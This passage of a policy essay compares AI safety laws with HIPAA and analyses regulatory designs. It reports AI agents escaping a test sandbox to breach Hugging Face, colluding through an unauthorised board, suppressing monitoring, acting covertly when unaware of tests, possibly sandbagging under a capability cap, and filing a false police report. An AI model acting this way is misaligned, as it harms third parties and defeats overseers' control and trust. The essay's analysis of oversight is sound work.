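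The lapses outsiders have caught are mostly late or missing documents. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it some weeks later. In May, xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework. Outsiders can check for such documents easily, just as OCR's auditors could look up privacy notices on a website. It is much harder for them to see whether a company applied its safeguards when a model crossed a threshold.

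In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The law had been in effect for about six weeks. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied.

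OpenAI's reading may be right, but OpenAI also wrote the sentence it is interpreting. When hospitals and OCR disagree about what "reasonable and appropriate" means, they are at least interpreting the regulator's wording.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, *Time* reported. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so its voluntary policy can be more or less ambitious than the document the state can enforce.

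SB 53 lets a developer materially change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Readers can then see which commitments the company has dropped, but the attorney general enforces the new text.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. *Agents* are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet.

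METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

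The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The measurable harm was therefore much smaller than in a typical hospital breach. OpenAI learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. It requires developers to cover risks from their own use of their models, including models that evade oversight, and this sort of event fits that description quite well. A single failure doesn't prove that the requirement is useless, just as one hospital breach doesn't prove that risk analyses are useless.

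The reporting duty fits the event less well. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face incident caused neither. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this duty applied. In Europe, the code of practice would give a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the EU's duties mainly concern models on the market, and these models were experimental.

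The deadlines also don't start until the company knows about the incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California counts its 15 days from discovery and New York its 72 hours from the developer's determination that an incident occurred. A company that takes a week to notice its agents attacking someone has broken neither deadline. HITECH is stricter, because its 60 days start when a hospital would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, so a hospital that never reads its logs can still miss the deadline.

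### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC and is based on two older laws rather than SB 53.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. He argues that everyone who relies on a connected computer is bearing the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

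The case rests mainly on danger to the public and on misleading statements, and less on a broken compliance duty. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but he uses that failure as evidence that its public assurances were false. The cases against defence contractors over their security scores worked in much the same way.

Critics of published safety policies tend to overlook that prosecutors can use a published promise as evidence if the developer breaks it. But that risk gives the developer's lawyers a reason to make its next promise vaguer.

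The remedies differ from SB 53's as well. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 occasions when it had lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 occasions, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each customer whom OpenAI misled, as California courts have done in some consumer cases, the penalty could be far larger. An order to stop the practices probably matters more than the penalty, because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

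The alleged gap between 80 and 27 suggests that a count of publicly known AI incidents would miss many, as the breach portal does. But the two figures may count different things, and the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, since many of these events may not have met SB 53's definition.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing him by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OCR, by contrast, can usually get a hospital's documents once it opens a review.

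#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection has some merit, since four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one of those companies. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia.

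The nonprofits are asking for court orders, not money. They also quote Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, in which the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry can cover. Shavell's judgment-proof problem arises for a company of any size if the harm is big enough.

Bonta's narrower claim is that OpenAI told the public it had the problem under control. The fact that other companies have the same problem doesn't rebut that. Pusateri pointed to stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI had already promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

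### Safety cases

OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection, uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

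The reviews draw on *safety cases*, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't reach the internet because the test computers aren't connected to it, and support this with the results of repeated attempts to connect.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In a risk analysis, a hospital can list a hundred dangers without claiming to have dealt with any of them. A safety case is more useful in this respect because its writer has to commit to a conclusion, and a reviewer can look for the weak step in the argument.

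A safety case works only if someone looks for the dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

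OpenAI faces a harder version of the problem because much of its evidence comes from monitoring the models, and the models can interfere with the monitoring. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. In November it reported that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

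None of the three state laws requires a safety case. The nearest legal equivalent is in the EU's code of practice, under which a provider must send the AI Office its reasons for judging a model's risks acceptable. Someone outside the company then reads the argument, but the provider doesn't have to send it until the model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI hadn't released.

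## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which designs they favour

An AI developer under the new laws is in roughly the same position as a hospital under HIPAA. Each describes its own risks, chooses its own safeguards, and may hear from the authorities only after something has gone wrong. HIPAA's record is a fair guide to what happens if nobody checks. Only nine of the 63 covered entities that OCR audited had a good risk analysis.

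AI developers have to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can spot the weak ones, as SaferAI did, but outsiders can't see whether a developer follows its framework. Like the hospital in the earlier example, a developer that could be fined only for a missing document would write the document and skip the safeguard. A regulator therefore has to check the safeguards as well as the framework.

In OCR's case files, a poor risk analysis was about as common among organisations drawn at random as among those that paid after a breach. An attorney general who investigates only the companies whose agents have escaped will likewise find gaps in their frameworks almost every time, since even the best frameworks scored badly in SaferAI's review. Finding gaps after an accident therefore won't show that the gaps caused it.

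### Where the comparison breaks down

#### A few rich companies

OCR's audits in 2016 and 2017 covered 207 organisations out of hundreds of thousands. The same number of audits spread over ten AI developers would be about 20 each. AI developers can also afford to spend more on compliance. One with $30 billion in revenue could spend $30 million a year on outside testing, or 0.1% of its revenue, while hospital groups say HHS's proposed Security Rule would strain rural hospitals. These differences help all compliance-based rules, but they help management-based rules most, because a regulator with so few companies has time to judge whether each company's plan makes sense.

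These lessons favour prescriptive rules less. Coglianese and Lazer thought such rules suited similar firms whose technology changes slowly. AI developers are similar, but their technology changes quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest review of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, so a test that a law names in January could be far too easy by December. A rule about something that changes slowly, such as keeping test computers off the internet, would last longer.

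Having so few companies also has drawbacks. The regulator will depend on them for information and probably for staff. Researchers will lack a good comparison group, because the ten developers all came under similar laws at about the same time. Their sample will also be small. The Florida study of breached hospitals had only 12 and was too small to settle much.

#### Harms that are rare or have never happened

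Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a good law would halve it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. Lawmakers could learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the law worked, and they will have no equivalent of the breach portal's 800 entries a year.

Smaller accidents appear to be more common, since OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. Whether AI meets the four conditions for outcome-based rules therefore depends on the kind of harm.

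| Condition | Agents escape a test and enter another company's systems | A criminal uses a model in a cyberattack | A model contributes to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Yes, if harmless escapes count | Probably, across millions of users | No |
| Visible | Often only to the developer, and sometimes late | The attack usually, the model's part often not | Yes |
| Traceable | Yes, if somebody keeps the logs | Seldom, since the criminal may have used several models | Uncertain |
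| Within the payer's means | Usually | Usually, for a large developer | No |

Liability fits escapes best, and disclosure duties could also work well for them if they cover near misses. For the cases in the last column, regulators must rely on rules that apply before harm occurs.

#### Harm larger than any company's assets

In health care, Shavell's judgment-proof problem mainly concerned small contractors with many records, but in AI it applies even to the richest companies. A company with $100 billion in assets that risks doing $1 trillion of harm faces at most a tenth of the deterrent it should. This weakens liability the most, and it also weakens large fines to some extent.

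#### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a firewall, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

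Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, altered models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware that they were in a test. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of the test, and more when they were less aware.

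Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made its cars pollute less in laboratory tests than on the road. An AI developer, by contrast, may train a model that behaves better in tests without meaning to or finding out, so the threat of punishment for cheating would do less to prevent it. This problem weakens performance limits most, but hardly affects rules about the model's surroundings, such as limits on which computers it can reach, because they work however the model behaves. A regulator could also require developers to compare how often a model misbehaves in tests and in ordinary use, much as the European Union added road tests for cars. A large gap would be a warning that the test results may be unreliable.

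### The rival designs

#### Leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply Coglianese's work on management-based rules to AI. They object to fixed rules because a regulator would have to know in advance what the right action is. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, wouldn't stop a model from discriminating, since it can learn to do so from postcodes. They think performance limits are often impractical too, because there are too many harmful outputs to define or monitor.

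Coglianese and Crum would make each company identify its risks, test for them, keep records and adjust, with people in charge throughout. Companies with a bad history would have to monitor more often, disclose more, or get the regulator's approval for their plans. Coglianese and Crum also want a central system for reporting incidents, and they accept specific rules where the right response is obvious. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks it for instructions on self-harm.

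As evidence for making AI companies plan for their own risks, Coglianese and Crum point out that toxic pollution fell in states that made factories plan reductions, and that illness from food fell after US regulators made producers plan for hazards. Both results could be measured, in pounds of chemicals or numbers of sick people. Security is harder to measure, and HIPAA, which also makes organisations plan for risks, has much weaker results. Coglianese and Crum also warn that without audits, companies may just "go through the motions".

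Their case against fixed rules is also weaker for the companies under the new frontier laws than for AI in general. It relies on AI systems varying widely, from film recommendations to self-driving cars. These laws cover a handful of developers that build similar models in similar ways, so a few shared rules would fit them better.

#### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, places safety requirements on a scale from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules that name the test to run. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but are harder to enforce, because somebody has to decide what they mean in each case. The paper examines nine safety practices, including tests for dangerous abilities and monitoring for misuse, and considers how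 specific each duty should be and who should specify it.

For now, Schuett and colleagues recommend regulating by principles, with close supervision, while the government urgently builds up its own expertise. The rules should then probably become more specific. This approach fits what Coglianese and Lazer said about technology that changes quickly, and it gives the regulator time to learn.

But the second stage may never come. HHS took more than 20 years to propose something more specific than "reasonable and appropriate", and by then hospitals had built their practices around the vague version and objected to the cost of changing. An AI law could avoid some of this by setting dates. For instance, it might replace the principle on protecting models from theft with a specific standard after three years unless the legislature votes otherwise.

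#### Liability and insurance

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), by Martin Kretschmer and colleagues, criticises the EU for regulating AI like a dangerous product, before any harm occurs. They would make liability the main tool and divide it between developers and the businesses that use their models, according to where the harm came from. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to know what data went into its model and how to retrain it.

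The legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses the harder case of harm that nobody could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a catastrophe. If one in 10,000 accidents of a certain kind would turn into a $1 trillion disaster, each ordinary accident would carry an extra $100 million in damages. Companies would then pay for the disaster in advance, through accidents small enough to pay for. Weil would also make developers strictly liable for some harms and require them to carry insurance.

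This extra award is the best answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it depends on a probability that nobody knows. If one expert puts it at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, the award could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion. A court also needs a victim with a claim, and many escapes harm nobody outside the company, so most of the 80 occasions at OpenAI would not have led to a lawsuit.

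Nuclear power offers a useful precedent for AI insurance. American reactor owners must buy private cover and share any accident costs above it, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body. Unlike health care, AI has what this arrangement needs, a small group of firms that can all pay.

#### Licensed private regulators

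Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, would require each developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator, with several regulators competing for its business. The government would set the outcomes and check whether the regulators achieve them. Competition is supposed to produce cheaper and cleverer methods of oversight than a government agency would invent, while the licence is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

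The payment card industry has a system close to the one Hadfield and Clark propose, and it didn't prevent leniency. Every approved company that scanned Rahaman and colleagues' test shop passed it even though it had serious flaws. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would also require the government to measure outcomes, which it can't do for harms that have never happened. In the later *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that the approach won't suit every case.

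Hospitals that belonged to health information exchanges had fewer breaches, possibly because an exchange suffers when one of its members is careless and so has its own reason to be strict. A private regulator that also insured the AI developers it oversaw would have the same incentive.

#### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders with access to a developer's confidential information check its claims about safety and security. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review of a system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

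Independent audits would have caught the defence contractors whose own scores were hundreds of points too high. But an auditor's independence depends on who picks and pays it. Some of the authors also work for organisations that could sell audits, including the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They may be right, and people who do this work know most about it, but lawmakers should expect them to favour audits. Accounting had a similar problem, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Illinois could have officials repeat some of its AI audits each year and publish any differences in the results.

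### A cap on measured capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed an industry-wide performance limit. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives this as the reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

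They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's abilities come mostly from how well it has learned to predict text. A model reads a text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its *loss* on that token is

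loss = −ln p.

The model's score is its average loss over a long text that it didn't see in training, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next jump in ability between 0.70 and 0.68. If these losses use natural logarithms, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 37% at a loss of 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and about 50% at 0.70 and 0.68.

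Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It is a number that a developer can calculate before release, and it doesn't depend on whether a model recognises a test. It also captures many of the improvements that come from using computers more efficiently, which the state laws miss because their thresholds are based on the amount of computing used in training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track.

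Perplexity also misses a lot because it measures only the first of the two main stages of training. In that stage, a model learns to predict text. In the second, *reinforcement learning* rewards it for good answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

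Ivanov estimates this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this kind. So a cap might slow progress by half at most, with the remaining speed plausibly between 35% and 75%. Ivanov isn't sure this applies to the leading companies, and a company that had hit the cap would presumably put more people and computers into the second stage.

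Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning and is easy to game, and a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

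Average loss per token is easy to game, partly because it depends on how text is divided into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 250 tokens is 250, an average of 1.00. If the developer switches to longer tokens and the same passage becomes 200 tokens, the average rises to 1.25, and the model looks weaker although it predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would prevent this trick but not others. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be brilliant at everything else.

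A cap also reverses the usual direction of cheating. Volkswagen had to make its cars look cleaner than they were, which took working pollution controls. A developer near the cap needs its model to look less capable than it is, which is simpler because the model can do badly on purpose. The developer would also be testing its own model on its own secret code, and companies' scores aren't comparable. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and suggests that scrutiny from regulators might discourage gaming.

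Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until someone settles those points, the cap is a voluntary commitment like the ones companies made to the White House in 2023, which they have a mixed record of keeping. Perplexity would be more useful as one of several alarms, any of which would trigger outside testing. A developer that wanted to avoid testing would then have to disguise its model on every measure at once.

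### One duty written in three ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to deal with the risk that a model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The wording of the legal duty determines what the regulator can see and what a developer can get away with.

The first version requires a document: *Before release, the developer must assess whether the model could help carry out a serious cyberattack, and record its findings and safeguards.* This is close to HIPAA's risk analysis. The developer writes, dates and files the document.

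If a model can break into a well-defended test network in 1% of attempts, a developer who lets it try 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successful attacks, and can truthfully report that. A criminal who runs it 1,000 times will almost certainly get in. The developer would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A regulator who reads only the conclusion can't tell a serious assessment from a lazy one, so the law should at least require developers to report the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the time it was given.

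The second version requires outside testing: *Testers chosen by the regulator must try to make the model carry out attacks, the developer must fix what they find, and the testers must then check the fixes.* This gives the regulator results that the developer didn't produce, and lets it compare the attacks' success rates before and after the fixes.

Developers could still fix only the failures that testers find. Suppose testers send 200 requests for help with an attack, 60 get past the safeguards, and the developer blocks those 60. The developer would then pass a repeat of the same test, even if perhaps 50 of 200 new requests of the same kind would get through. The second round therefore has to use new requests, and the testers must confirm that the model they examined is the one that customers get. They also need to test the model with its safeguards off, since thieves or clever users may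 remove them. A model that can tell it is being tested could hide what it can do, so testers should also look at records of its ordinary work.

The third version requires no specific precautions: *The developer must pay for losses from any cyberattack in which its model played a substantial part.* The regulator needs to observe only the attack, the loss and the model's role. The model's role is hard to observe because the evidence is mostly in the developer's logs.

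Suppose an attack would do $50 billion in damage, and a $20 million safeguard would cut its probability from 0.5% to 0.3%. The safeguard would reduce expected damage by $100 million, which is its value to society. But suppose the developer could pay only $5 billion in compensation, and victims have a 30% chance of tracing the attack to its model.

| Arrangement | Chance of tracing | Most the developer side could pay | Value of the safeguard to the developer |
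|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 30% | $5 billion | $3 million |
| Logs held by an outsider | 90% | $5 billion | $9 million |
| Compulsory insurance | 30% | $20 billion | $12 million |
| Both | 90% | $20 billion | $36 million |

The developer buys the safeguard only if both are present. The insurer must also be able to check that the safeguard is there, or the premium won't reflect it.

| Version of the duty | What the regulator could observe | How a developer could comply on paper only |
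|---|---|---|
| Document | That the assessment exists, and what it covers | Run a few easy tests, or adapt a consultant's template |
| Outside testing and checked fixes | Attack rates before and after fixes, on the released model | Block only the requests that testers used, or submit a different version |
| Liability | Attacks, losses and, with good logs, the model's part | Keep few logs, put the model in a subsidiary with little money, or, if courts ask only for reasonable care, write a thick file |

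The evidence from hospitals and card payments favours the second version for severe attacks, combined with liability for losses that a developer can pay. The document is still useful, because testers can use it to decide where to look and a court can use it to establish what the developer knew, but the penalty shouldn't depend on it.

### Data to collect from the start

Researchers can't tell whether HIPAA made hospitals safer, largely because OCR never collected the figures needed to interpret its breach counts. AI regulators can still avoid this problem.

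| What to record | Gap in the HIPAA data |
|---|---|
| Every model above the legal threshold, with dates of training, internal use and release | Nobody knows how many organisations could have had a large breach in a given year |
| Hours that agents run, in tests and in daily work | The portal doesn't show how much data an organisation holds |
| Every loss of control, harmless or not, with the dates it began and somebody noticed | Many early breaches went undetected for months or years |
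| Whose model it was, and who filed the report | Contractors' breaches appeared under their clients' names |
| Results of the same confidential tests, run by the same outside team each year | OCR had no regular measure of security apart from breaches |
| Safeguards that an outsider saw working on a given day | Surveys recorded only whether a hospital had a tool |
| Every version of each safety framework | OCR saw most risk analyses only after a breach |

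The share of incidents that companies notice is the hardest of these to measure, but a regulator could estimate it by staging some. If inspectors staged 50 escapes at a developer without warning the monitoring staff, and the staff caught 35, they would be catching about 70%. If the company reported 28 real escapes that year, the true number would probably be nearer 40. The 70% figure would be too high if real escapes are harder to spot than staged ones, and too low if they are easier. Nobody has done anything comparable for health care breaches.

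With so few developers, a regulator could run its experiments on teams instead of companies. If ten developers each have 20 teams running agents, it could pick 100 of the 200 teams at random for surprise inspections. If the inspected teams had 20 incidents and the others 40, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The true effect might be larger, because the uninspected teams would learn something from inspected teams in the same company.

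A regulator could keep commercially sensitive figures confidential and let approved researchers analyse them. Developers will object that much of this information is sensitive, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each just published figures that help their competitors, which suggests that developers can disclose some of it. The timing is more urgent, because regulators who start counting incidents in 2027 will have one year of figures from before Illinois's audits begin, which is more than anyone has for the Security Rule.
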